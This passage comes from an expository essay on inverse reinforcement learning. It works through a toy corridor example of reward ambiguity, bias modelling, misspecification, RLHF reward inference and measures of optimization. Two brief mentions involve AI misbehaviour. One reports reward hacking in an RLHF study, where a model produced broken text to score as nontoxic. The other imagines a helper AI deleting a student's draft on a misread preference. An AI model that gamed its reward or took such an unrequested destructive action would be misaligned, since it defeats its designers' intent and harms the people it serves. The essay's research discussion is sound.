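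These results about policies also become weaker when we have only runs, such as the four moves from cell 2, which never visit cells 0 and 1. Suppose each move that ends in cell 0 earns 0.7. From cell 1, the best plan is to go left and stay in cell 0. From cell 2, cell 0 is far enough away that going right is still better, so we see the same run as before. We can still infer from the run that the reward for cell 0 is at most 0.81, because with a higher reward the agent would have gone left from cell 2.

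### When the ambiguity matters

We often don't need to know the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues give a simple test of whether ambiguity in the data is harmful. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question we want to use the reward for.

The cell-6 reward and its shaped version produce the same optimal policies, so we could use either to train a second agent to act optimally in the same corridor. Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied are good enough for this purpose, and the main exception is error-free comparisons. But the choice of reward matters if the second agent looks only one move ahead. In cell 2, the original reward gives it no reason to prefer either direction, while the shaped reward gives it 0.7 for going right and −1.1 for going left.

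The test also helps us decide which differences between rewards are differences between goals. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the layout of the corridor, as long as we apply the formula to every possible move and keep the same γ. If the agent is perfectly rational, I think we can treat the original and shaped rewards as two ways of writing the same goal. We can't do this with a reward that only penalizes moving left. Suppose we add a one-way passage from the left wall of cell 0 to cell 6. Starting from cell 2, an agent rewarded for being in cell 6 now goes left, because the passage saves it a move, while an agent penalized only for moving left still goes right.

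The passage causes another difficulty for an observer who learned the reward in the original corridor. There, an agent that moved left from cell 0 always stayed in cell 0. Its behavior was the same whether the reward for moving left from cell 0 to cell 6 was 100 or -100, so a learned reward function could contain either number. Once the passage is open, the agent can make that move, and the number strongly affects which behavior is best.

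The problem arises even when no new kind of move becomes possible. Suppose the floor is slippery, and an agent that tries to move right from cell 3 reaches cell 4 with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. The true reward for both outcomes is 0. Now consider a false reward of −5 for reaching cell 4 and 45 for slipping. It also averages 0, so it fits equally well:

0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 45 = 0

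If the floor gets a little more slippery and the probability of slipping rises to 0.2, the average under the false reward becomes 5:

0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 45 = 5

We could have given the second average any value by solving two equations for the two rewards. The equations have a solution whenever the two sets of probabilities differ. Skalse and colleagues prove the general case in their Theorem 4.2. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any list of numbers with one for each combination of state and action, some reward function gives every action the same value as the true reward under the first dynamics. Under the second, its average reward matches the list for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. Since optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies depend on the values of actions, observing either kind under the first dynamics cannot rule out this reward function.

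The theorem concerns which rewards the data permit, and a sensible algorithm might never select one this strange. The false reward also gets stranger as the change in dynamics gets smaller. If the probability of slipping rises only from 0.1 to 0.11, the false reward needs values of −50 and 450 to produce the same average of 5. An algorithm biased toward small rewards would therefore be less likely to select it, but because of that bias and not because of anything in the agent's behavior.

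The result also depends on letting the reward vary with where a move ends. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, it can't be redistributed among the possible next states, and the values of the actions identify it completely. Skalse and colleagues caution that this restriction may not be warranted, because it assumes that the agent cares about an outcome only for what it can do next. Watching the agent under both sets of dynamics would also reduce the ambiguity.

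### How algorithms break ties

An algorithm that returns a single reward function has to choose among those that fit the behavior. According to IISc's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers choose by adding a second objective, which varies with the application.

Ng and Russell chose the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, their method for small environments maximizes the gap between the best action and the next best, summed over all states. It limits the size of the rewards, because otherwise scaling them up would widen the gaps indefinitely. It also subtracts a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, which favors rewards that are zero in most states.

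Suppose the corridor agent always goes right and the reward for arriving in each cell must be between −1 and 1. The gaps add up to 2 × (W(6) − W(0)), so we can work out which reward the method picks for each λ:

| λ | Reward for arriving in cell 6 | Reward for arriving in any other cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is description (c), and any λ between 2 and about 9.4 gives the same result. The last row is the zero reward, which the method was meant to avoid. The agent's behavior is the same in all three rows, so the rewards differ only because of the analyst's choice of λ. No λ will produce a reward equal to the cell number, or any scaled-down version of it, because a positive reward in cells 1 to 5 always narrows the total gap. If the agent were optimizing for being as far right as possible, this method would always give the wrong answer.

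A large margin is useful when training a robot because the reward needs to clearly favor the demonstrated behavior. A reward with few nonzero entries is also easy to check. But the reward that favors an agent's behavior by the largest margin isn't necessarily the agent's goal.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy methods in 2008. The observer picks some features of the runs, such as whether the agent reached cell 6, and records how often they occur. Many patterns of behavior would produce the same frequencies. These methods pick the most random of them, which in a deterministic environment like the corridor makes the probability of each run proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

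There are 16 possible sequences of four moves from cell 2, and only one of them reaches cell 6. If reaching it earns w and nothing else earns anything, the probability of that sequence is

eʷ / (eʷ + 15)

With w = 0, all 16 sequences are equally likely, so the zero reward no longer fits an agent that consistently goes right. If the agent reached cell 6 in nine runs out of ten, w would have to be about 4.9, and the other 15 sequences would share the remaining 10% equally. If it reached cell 6 every time, no finite w would be large enough.

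This approach adds as little as possible to what the observer measured, but it can only be as good as the choice of features. An observer who counted moves to the right would get a reward that makes a run with three of them more likely than a run with none, even though both fail equally under the reward for reaching cell 6. A unique pattern of behavior also doesn't determine a unique reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy from the related maximum causal entropy method leaves the reward open to the same changes as a Boltzmann-rational policy does. The answer 4.9 is unique only because we allowed a single feature.

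Bayesian methods can avoid choosing a single reward function by using Bayes' rule to compute a probability distribution over reward functions, called the posterior. Someone who needs a single reward can take the posterior's average. But when two rewards predict the same behavior, such as one for the coin and one for cell 6, their relative probability stays the same as in the prior, however much of that behavior is observed.

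For example, suppose the prior treats the rewards for the 14 combinations of cell and move as independent, each with a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cell-6 reward then has about 450 times the prior density of its shaped version, because the shaped version contains larger numbers. More runs in the same corridor wouldn't change this ratio. A third reward, which gives 6/7 for a move that ends in cell 6 and −1/7 for every other move, has a slightly higher prior density than the cell-6 reward. It is also a shaped version of the cell-6 reward, with a potential of 10/7 in every cell.

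The prior's ranking of rewards is informative if it reflects real knowledge about the agent, but it means very little if the analyst chose the prior for convenience, as people often choose the normal distribution. The Bayesian approach still seems the best of the three for attributing goals, because the whole posterior shows which rewards can't be distinguished from the behavior.

### Inferring rewards from language models

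Researchers have recently applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model, usually trained on people's preferences, scores the language model's responses, and training pushes the language model toward responses with higher scores. RLHF is a good test of inverse reinforcement learning because the experimenters know which reward they used and can compare it with the one they infer.

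In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then used a maximum-margin method to look for a reward that scored nontoxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original model. This reward was a weighted sum of the features in the original model's internal representation of the text. The best inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or nontoxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

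The method made 60 passes through the data and produced 60 different reward models. Eight of the best had similar accuracy but scored text differently. Some gave toxic sentences very low scores, while others gave nontoxic sentences very high ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it offers several interpretations that could reflect differences in human preferences. I don't find this convincing, since the training reward came from a single toxicity classifier. The eight models are better evidence that the comparison does little to constrain the scores.

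Although many other reward functions would have fit the same behavior, training the language model again with a good inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it with the original. For the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic output was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after RLHF with the original reward, and 6.2% with the inferred one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%.

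*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used a Bayesian method on a similar task, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. It gave each feature's weight a normal prior centered on zero, and treated each response from the trained model as one that a noisy judge had preferred to the untrained model's response. It split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

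In the 1-billion-parameter model, the posterior became narrower in every round. Training with the average reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designers wanted. In this case, the model avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, broken text. Training with rewards from later rounds didn't cause this, and it reduced toxicity about as well as training with the original reward. In a second test, on helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the trained model's response about 73% of the time, with little difference between models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

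Bou and colleagues also compared updating in five rounds with updating once. The log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which measures how large a range of rewards remains plausible, was −196 with one round and −897 with five. They take this as evidence that sequential updating makes the reward more identifiable. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior however we divide the data. The difference must therefore come from the approximation they used to compute the posterior or, if the five rounds used more data, from the extra data.

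A narrow posterior shows only that few rewards of the assumed form fit the behavior. Bou and colleagues assume the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, which they acknowledge is restrictive for complex behavior.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) argues that earlier work on language models inherited the ambiguity of classical inverse reinforcement learning by treating all pairs of responses equally. Its method emphasizes failures, and the paper reports that this produces sharper and more stable rewards. This could help when the ordinary examples are easy and many rewards get them right. But if two rewards give the same difference in score for every pair, weighting the pairs differently cannot distinguish them.

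Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, are more explicit about what they can't recover. They assume that RLHF found the best tradeoff between earning reward and staying close to the original model, which gives a formula for each response:

reward = β × log(probability after RLHF / probability before RLHF) + a term that depends only on the prompt

In this formula, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. To estimate the reward, they trained a network to pick the trained model's response out of a set whose other responses all came from the original model. The network's scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every setup they tested. New models trained on the inferred reward won close to half of their comparisons with models trained on the true reward.

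The prompt term is a case of potential shaping, since it adds the same amount to the reward for every response to a given prompt. Beigi and colleagues say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that faithfully explains how RLHF changed the model's behavior. This is reasonable for their purpose of finding the features of responses that earn undeserved reward. The missing term would matter if we wanted to know which prompts the model would rather receive. A model that could influence which prompts it received might act on such a preference, and its responses to prompts chosen by someone else would give us no evidence of it.

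## Separating what a system wants from how it falls short

All of these ambiguities remain even when the observer knows the agent's planner, and nobody knows the planner of a human being. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we assume the student is rational, we have to conclude that they wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it. If we assume instead that people underestimate how long work takes, we can conclude from the same behavior that the student wanted to finish on time.

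### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the environment and the agent's full policy, so further observation would provide no new information. The observer must find a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy.

They first prove that every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy. In the one-line proof, the planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Moving the coin in the corridor doesn't rule out any reward function, because the planner can ignore the reward there too and return whatever the agent does.

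Armstrong and Mindermann then build three pairs directly from the policy. They call these pairs degenerate. For an agent that goes right in every cell, they are:

| Planner | Reward for moving right | Reward for moving left |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: goes right whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

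The indifferent planner gives us description (d), the habit, in which the agent wants nothing. The goal paired with the greedy planner is trivial, because it rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does. The same construction works for any of the 128 policies. If the agent went left in cell 1, we would swap the two rewards for that cell.

The agent never makes a mistake according to the indifferent and greedy pairs, and makes one at every step according to the anti-greedy pair. None of these pairs describes an agent that wants something and sometimes fails to get it, which is how we usually think of people.

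Reversing both signs also works for more sensible pairs. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward R as p would treat its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If we give −p the reward −R, the two minus signs cancel and we get p(R), the original policy. Applying this to description (a) gives description (e), the agent that wants to avoid the coin but always picks the worst move. The equation holds in every environment, so neither moving the coin nor making the floor slippery can distinguish the two agents.

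They even make the same mistakes. If (a) is Boltzmann-rational and goes left 20% of the time in cell 2, so does its reversed version. We can learn a lot about the reward from an agent's mistakes when we know the planner, but here we can't use them to determine whether the agent likes or dislikes the coin.

This matters if someone wants to use the inferred reward to help the agent. The regret of a policy is how much less it earns than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret any policy could have.

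The corridor shows why. Let rewards range from −1 to 1, with γ = 0.9, so that discounted sums range from −10 to 10 and the largest possible regret is 20. Suppose the agent's true reward is either R, which gives 1 for every move left and −1 for every move right, or −R. If the helper's policy earns v under R, it earns −v under −R, so its regret is 10 − v under R and 10 + v under −R. These add up to 20, so at least one must be 10 or more. Choosing every move at random gives a regret of exactly 10 in both cases.

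The theorem identifies possibilities a helper can't rule out, but it doesn't show how likely they are. A helper with a good reason to favor R over −R can expect to do much better than this, but that reason has to come from something other than the agent's behavior.

### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity, the obvious criterion for choosing among pairs, does not favor a sensible pair over the degenerate ones, even though the degenerate ones look contrived. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description.

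Suppose we have the shortest program that describes a planner-reward pair producing the policy. We can run its planner on its reward to get the policy, and a few more lines of code will turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, one pair combines a planner that returns this policy whatever the reward is with a reward of zero. The descriptions of the degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one.

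This is true even when the agent's behavior is complicated. If the coin could be in any of the seven cells, a full table of the agent's moves would need 49 entries, and "head for the coin" would be much shorter. But a degenerate pair can use that description too, with a planner that heads for the coin and ignores the reward.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds little complexity, since each needs only one extra minus sign.

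These arguments assume a programming language in which the extra steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the steps never add more than some small number of bits, c, but they leave it to intuition how small c should be. Their claims have the following status:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward fits every policy under some planner | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair that fits | Proved for reasonable languages |
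| Reversing both signs changes a pair's length by at most c bits | Proved for reasonable languages |
| The pair that people would find sensible is much longer than the shortest one | Conjectured |

They give three arguments for the conjecture. First, a sensible pair has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to account for differences like this.

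Second, people disagree about what counts as a bias. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently. People also disagree about which answers to Allais's choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. So any sensible pair contains information about whoever judged it sensible. Third, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to derive such a pair from behavior.

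These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but human behavior is complicated too, and the proved results still allow the sensible pair to be the shortest one. The shortest program that produces a person's behavior might work by running their desires through their habits of thought. If so, the degenerate pairs could be slightly longer because they would have to contain the sensible pair.

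The best response is that a program could predict every purchase without marking which part of the price was due to bias, and adding those marks would take extra bits. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, because the shortest program might happen to keep the two parts separate anyway.

The problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, its reversed version would be at most c bits longer. A few bits can matter. If a prior halves a description's weight for every extra bit, a pair that is 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. But which of the two pairs is shorter depends on the language used to describe them.

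Engineers often write programs that minimize a loss instead of maximizing a reward. One such program might give the coin a score of −1 and pick the move with the lowest total score. We can describe it as wanting the coin, if we call the score a loss, or as wanting to avoid the coin but always picking the worst move, if we call the score a reward. Both descriptions fit the same program, so we can't use its simplicity to choose between them.

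A commenter named Veedrac suggested that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person competently pursuing a good outcome from one "nega-competently" pursuing a bad one. Armstrong (2019) replies in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose, not a fact about the world. The cost example supports this when the two descriptions apply to the same machine. Veedrac's suggestion is more promising when they apply to machines that work differently, but then the evidence would come from inside the agent, not from its behavior.

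Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one very simple half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as a planner that is indifferent in cells 0 to 3 and greedy in cells 4 to 6.

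### Assumptions that behavior cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions. The essay *Normative assumptions* defines these as assumptions that can distinguish between pairs that produce the same policy. The assumption that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, for example, rules out description (e). We make assumptions like this all the time and often agree about them, which is why we can usually tell when a friend has made a mistake.

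It can matter a great deal whether people's behavior reflects what they want or a flaw in how they pursue it. Suppose people buy a product only after seeing a manipulative ad. One explanation is that they are rational and the ad makes them want the product. Another is that their desires stayed the same and the ad interfered with their planning. Both explanations predict the same purchases, with and without the ad, but only the second implies that the advertiser has made its customers worse off.

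If we ask people what they want, we need another normative assumption to treat their answers as evidence about their desires. What someone says is also behavior, and an agent that always picks the worst move for its goals could pick its words just as badly.

Another essay, *Normative assumptions*, considers one such assumption, that people are often right when they say they regret something. If the corridor agent reached cell 6 and said it wished it had gone to cell 0, this would count against descriptions (a), (b) and (c). But people's regrets are sometimes mistaken, so we would need a detailed account of when to trust them. A system that relied on this assumption alone might also learn to minimize regret instead of giving people what they want. The essay suggests asking people which of their regrets are genuine, though this assumes they answer correctly.

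The essay on emotions and narratives also treats strong feelings and the stories people tell about themselves as evidence of their preferences. This evidence can conflict, and the essay accepts that different people and cultures would resolve the conflicts very differently.

Programmers often make normative assumptions without noticing. In an online talk, Armstrong described a programmer whose clickbait filter removes something it shouldn't. The programmer treats this as a bug and fixes it, but no objective standard determines what the filter should have kept. The fix adds the programmer's own values to the system, and it tends to work because people's values are similar.

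*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether we should even try to separate a person's reward function from how they fall short of it. It argues that people have limited resources for thinking, hold values that they can't compare on a single scale, and partly construct their preferences. If someone has no settled preference until they are asked, there may be no reward function to recover, even with the best normative assumptions.

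### Modeling biases and learning them

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to model particular biases. For example, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but some of them also prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. An agent with a constant discount factor would never reverse its preference this way. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this reversal because it discounts delays in the near future more steeply than delays further away.

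A wrong model of how a system falls short can be worse than no model. Shah and colleagues point out that someone who explained the graduate student's behavior by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Suppose the agent in the corridor gets a reward of 1 for each move that ends in cell 0 and 100 for each move that ends in cell 6, but it plans only two moves ahead. From cell 2, it can reach cell 0 within two moves but not cell 6, so it goes left. An observer who assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, with γ = 0.9, would conclude that the reward for cell 0 is at least 81% as large as the reward for cell 6, when it is actually 1% as large.

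*Human irrationality* (2021) tested the effect of mistakes like this in randomly generated environments and a driving simulation. When the observer knew which bias the agent had, some biases made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier. But these differences were small compared with the harm from wrongly assuming that the agent was Boltzmann-rational.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated 12 agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven rewarded squares. The agents included a perfectly rational one, a shortsighted one, and ones that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the agents also had random noise in their choices. They used a neural network as the planner.

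The researchers tried two ways of getting around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In the first, they trained the network on 7,000 examples where they knew the agent's reward, then used it to infer the reward in 1,000 others. In the second, they knew none of the rewards but assumed the agent was close to rational. They first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behavior.

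They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the true reward this earned, as a share of the maximum. They also tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves after they rearranged the walls:

| Method | Share of maximum reward, average for all agents | Correct predictions for the perfectly rational agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% | 61.3% |
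| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Start near rationality, then learn both | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both with no starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is the most important for goal attribution. Without the assumption that the agent was nearly rational, the method predicted behavior best but inferred rewards that were almost useless. This version also made the best predictions for each of the five biased agents without noise. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since a planner and a reward can each be wrong but still predict well together.

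Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two successful methods because a neural network plans imperfectly. For the perfectly rational agent, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. But that holds only if we already have nearly the right planner. The exact planner earned only 8.7% for the Boltzmann-rational agent, and its average of 71.9% was lower than that of either learning method.

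A larger limitation is that all the agents were simulated and used the same planner for every task. Real people may have different biases in different situations, so a planner learned in one situation may not work in another.

Economists also use known rewards to infer the rest of an agent's decision-making. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behavior as the product of a reward, a discount factor and beliefs about what each action will lead to. We can't identify all three from behavior alone. But if we assume that the player serving in a game gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, we can infer that player's beliefs, given some restrictions on their form. The assumption that players want to win is normative, but we have good reason to make it because we know what games are for.

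Agents that are still learning pose a further problem because they don't yet know how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) first assumes only that the agent has no regret in the long run, meaning roughly that its average losses from bad choices shrink toward zero. From this, one can infer the agent's preferred action in each state but nothing general about how it ranks the others. Assuming the agent is Boltzmann-rational gives a bound on the error in the inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often the agent visited each state. But the paper acknowledges that this isn't a realistic model of human limitations, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to know the exact value of every action.

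### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Since no model of human planning will be perfect, we need to know how much a small error matters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the standard planning models can tolerate. If we assume perfect rationality, any kind of error could lead us to infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

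Assuming Boltzmann rationality is much safer. The inferred reward will have the right optimal policies as long as the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. For example, suppose the corridor agent wants to be in cell 6 but goes left by accident 10% of the time in every cell. An observer who assumes β = 1 would infer that going right is worth about 2.2 more than going left in each cell. The true difference is only 1.39 in cell 2, but the observer would still correctly conclude that going right is best.

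If we also want the reward to rank all the other policies correctly, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of β. Neither standard allows any error in the discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) then asked how large the resulting errors could be. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. Even for an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

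To see how this can happen, suppose the corridor agent gets 1 for each move that ends in cell 6 and has γ = 0.9, but the observer assumes that γ = 0.91. The observer could infer a version of this reward shaped with γ = 0.91 and a potential of −50 times the cell number. From cell 2, it gives these discounted sums:

| | Always go right | Always go left |
|---|---|---|
| With γ = 0.91, as the observer assumes | 108.4 | 100.0 |
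| With γ = 0.9, as the agent really has | 80.1 | 99.5 |

The inferred reward fits the agent's behavior under the observer's assumption, but someone who optimized it with the correct discount factor would go left in every cell. Like the false reward for the slippery floor, this one requires large values (−36.5 for going right from cell 2 and 54.5 for going left), so an algorithm that favors small rewards would be unlikely to select it. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the rewards we consider could avoid the problem, but only if the true reward is still among them.

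They also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the reward. If a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 gets only 0.001 for each move that ends in cell 6, it goes right from cell 5 with probability 0.5005. If it loses 0.001 instead, the probability is 0.4998. We would need to see roughly two million moves from cell 5 to distinguish these agents with much confidence, although they want opposite things. Considering only large rewards wouldn't solve this, because potential shaping can make a reward much larger without changing the agent's behavior.

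Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a very small bias can cause a very large error, but their example requires the bias to affect exactly the actions that the observer happened to see. They then assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters. This roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Under this assumption, they prove that

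average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed planners

Here c measures the strength of the concavity, and the divergence measures how differently the two planners behave when given the true reward. Better models of people therefore guarantee a smaller maximum error. In experiments with grids and a lunar landing game, small errors in the planner didn't cause large errors in the reward, including when the researchers used a bias derived from real human players.

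Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the squared difference between rewards, because two very small rewards can be close but rank all policies in opposite orders. Both problems seriously limit the guarantee, though the experiments suggest that the worst cases may be uncommon in practice.

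We also can't use the guarantee to check whether we have the right planner, because calculating the divergence requires knowing how the agent behaves given its true reward, and the true reward is what we are trying to infer. If we mistook description (e) for description (a), our model would predict every move correctly, but the divergence could be very large.

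## Whether the end state a system reaches is what it was optimizing for

The methods so far all assume something about the agent's planner. Under the end-state rule, which is simpler and ignores the planner, a system was optimizing for the state in which it ended. The corridor agent finished in cell 6, so by this rule its goal was to be in cell 6. The rule needs only one observation and often gives the right answer. For example, a parcel usually ends up at the address on its label.

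But an agent that chose its four moves by flipping a coin would also finish in some cell, and under the rule that cell would be its goal. Keeping the rule therefore requires a way to tell which endings need explaining. The best-known attempt measures how unlikely the ending was.

### Measuring optimization in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from a preference ordering and a set of possible outcomes. Take the share of those outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred. The optimization power in bits is then

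log₂(1 / share)

Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. The *Optimization* page on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, gives the example of a solution that random tries would match or beat about once in a million, which scores 19.9 bits.

Alex Altair, who studies the theory of agents, extends this in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) to any ordering of states, whether or not anyone prefers the states at the top. In one example, space probes on a foggy planet covered in craters keep rolling to the same few places. The ordering there is "lower is better", although nothing in a crater represents it. Altair also replaces the share of outcomes with a probability based on what the observer would have expected without any optimization.

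For the corridor, suppose the observer ranks cells by their number and would have expected four random moves from cell 2. An agent that moves at random can finish in only five of the seven cells:

| Final cell | Chance of finishing there | Chance of finishing there or higher | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4/16 | 5/16 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 11/16 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 12/16 | 0.4 |
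| 0 | 4/16 | 16/16 | 0 |

The agent that went right four times scores 4 bits. A perfectly rational agent that wants to be as far right as possible always reaches cell 6, while a random one gets there one time in sixteen. Reaching cell 6 therefore shifts the odds toward the rational agent by 16 to 1, which is also 4 bits.

An outcome's score in bits doesn't always match the evidence it gives for an optimizer, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected. If every optimizer in the area exerts at least 100 bits, an outcome that scores 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer. Similarly, when the agent in the corridor finishes in cell 4, that outcome scores 1.7 bits, but a perfectly rational agent heading right would never have stopped there.

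The score also depends on what the observer expected. If all seven cells had seemed equally likely, reaching cell 6 would score only 2.8 bits. If the floor sloped so steeply that anything on it moved right nine times out of ten, reaching cell 6 would score 0.6 bits. Altair accepts this and recommends choosing the expectation to suit what one wants to measure.

Some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) found this dependence troubling, because someone who knew exactly how an optimizer worked would never find its results surprising. One reply considers a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot exerts 11 bits of optimization. Knowing how the robot works doesn't change that number, because the comparison is with a room without the robot. This is a good answer when someone can run the comparison, but for the corridor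 agent it isn't obvious whether the replacement should be a random walker, a stationary object or a rolling ball.

Using this measure also means deciding against description (e), in which the agent wants to avoid the coin but always picks the worst move. In an ordering that puts the coin's cell, cell 6, last, every possible outcome ranks at least as high as the one the agent reached, so it scores zero. The measure counts only success, so an observer who uses it assumes that systems do better than chance at getting what they want. This is one of the normative assumptions that can't be inferred from behavior.

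### Choosing the target afterward

Both versions of the measure start from a known ordering, but someone trying to infer a goal doesn't have one. Altair raises the resulting paradox in *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023). If every ordering is legitimate, an observer can wait until the system stops and then rank its final state alone at the top. The score then depends on the probability of that one state, which is usually tiny, so almost any trajectory looks strongly optimized. In a continuous system, where a single state has probability zero, the score is infinite.

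One remedy is to make the observer pay for choosing late. Yudkowsky suggests treating evidence as a budget. Some of it goes toward working out what the optimizer wants and some toward working out how powerful it is, and the hypothesis is worthwhile only if it explains enough of what remains to cover those costs. In the corridor, picking one target from five possible final cells costs log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits:

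| Final cell | Bits with that cell ranked first | Bits after paying for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.9 |

Before the penalty, an agent that moves at random scores 2.0 bits on average, entirely because the observer fits the target to the result. After the penalty, its average is −0.3. In the corridor or any other setting, a random system can't average above zero as long as the observer spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible targets and penalizes each according to its probability.

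The charge does not distinguish cell 6 from cell 1, however. An agent can finish in cell 1 only by moving left three times, hitting the wall on the third move, and then moving right. That sequence is exactly as unlikely as four moves to the right. Most people would still say that the agent in cell 6 was probably pursuing a goal and the agent in cell 1 was probably wandering.

An observer who had named cell 6 before the agent moved could count all 4 bits as evidence, without subtracting any for the choice of cell. The agent's moves would be the same, but a correct prediction is better evidence than an explanation made up later. The observer must have had some reason to name cell 6, presumably the coin, and that reason is not part of the agent's behavior.

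A system's score also depends on when we stop watching. Mateusz Bagiński argues in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) that an ordering of states doesn't determine how to score a whole trajectory. We also have to pick the moment that counts as the end, or a test for whether the system has settled down. After two moves, the corridor agent is in cell 4, and an ordering made to fit gives it 2 bits. Suppose it reaches cell 6 and then keeps pressing against the wall. Its score is 4 bits after four moves, 5 after five and 3.4 after six, and it eventually approaches 2.8. The score keeps changing while the agent stays in cell 6 because the chance of finding a random walker there changes with the number of moves.

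### Favoring simple targets

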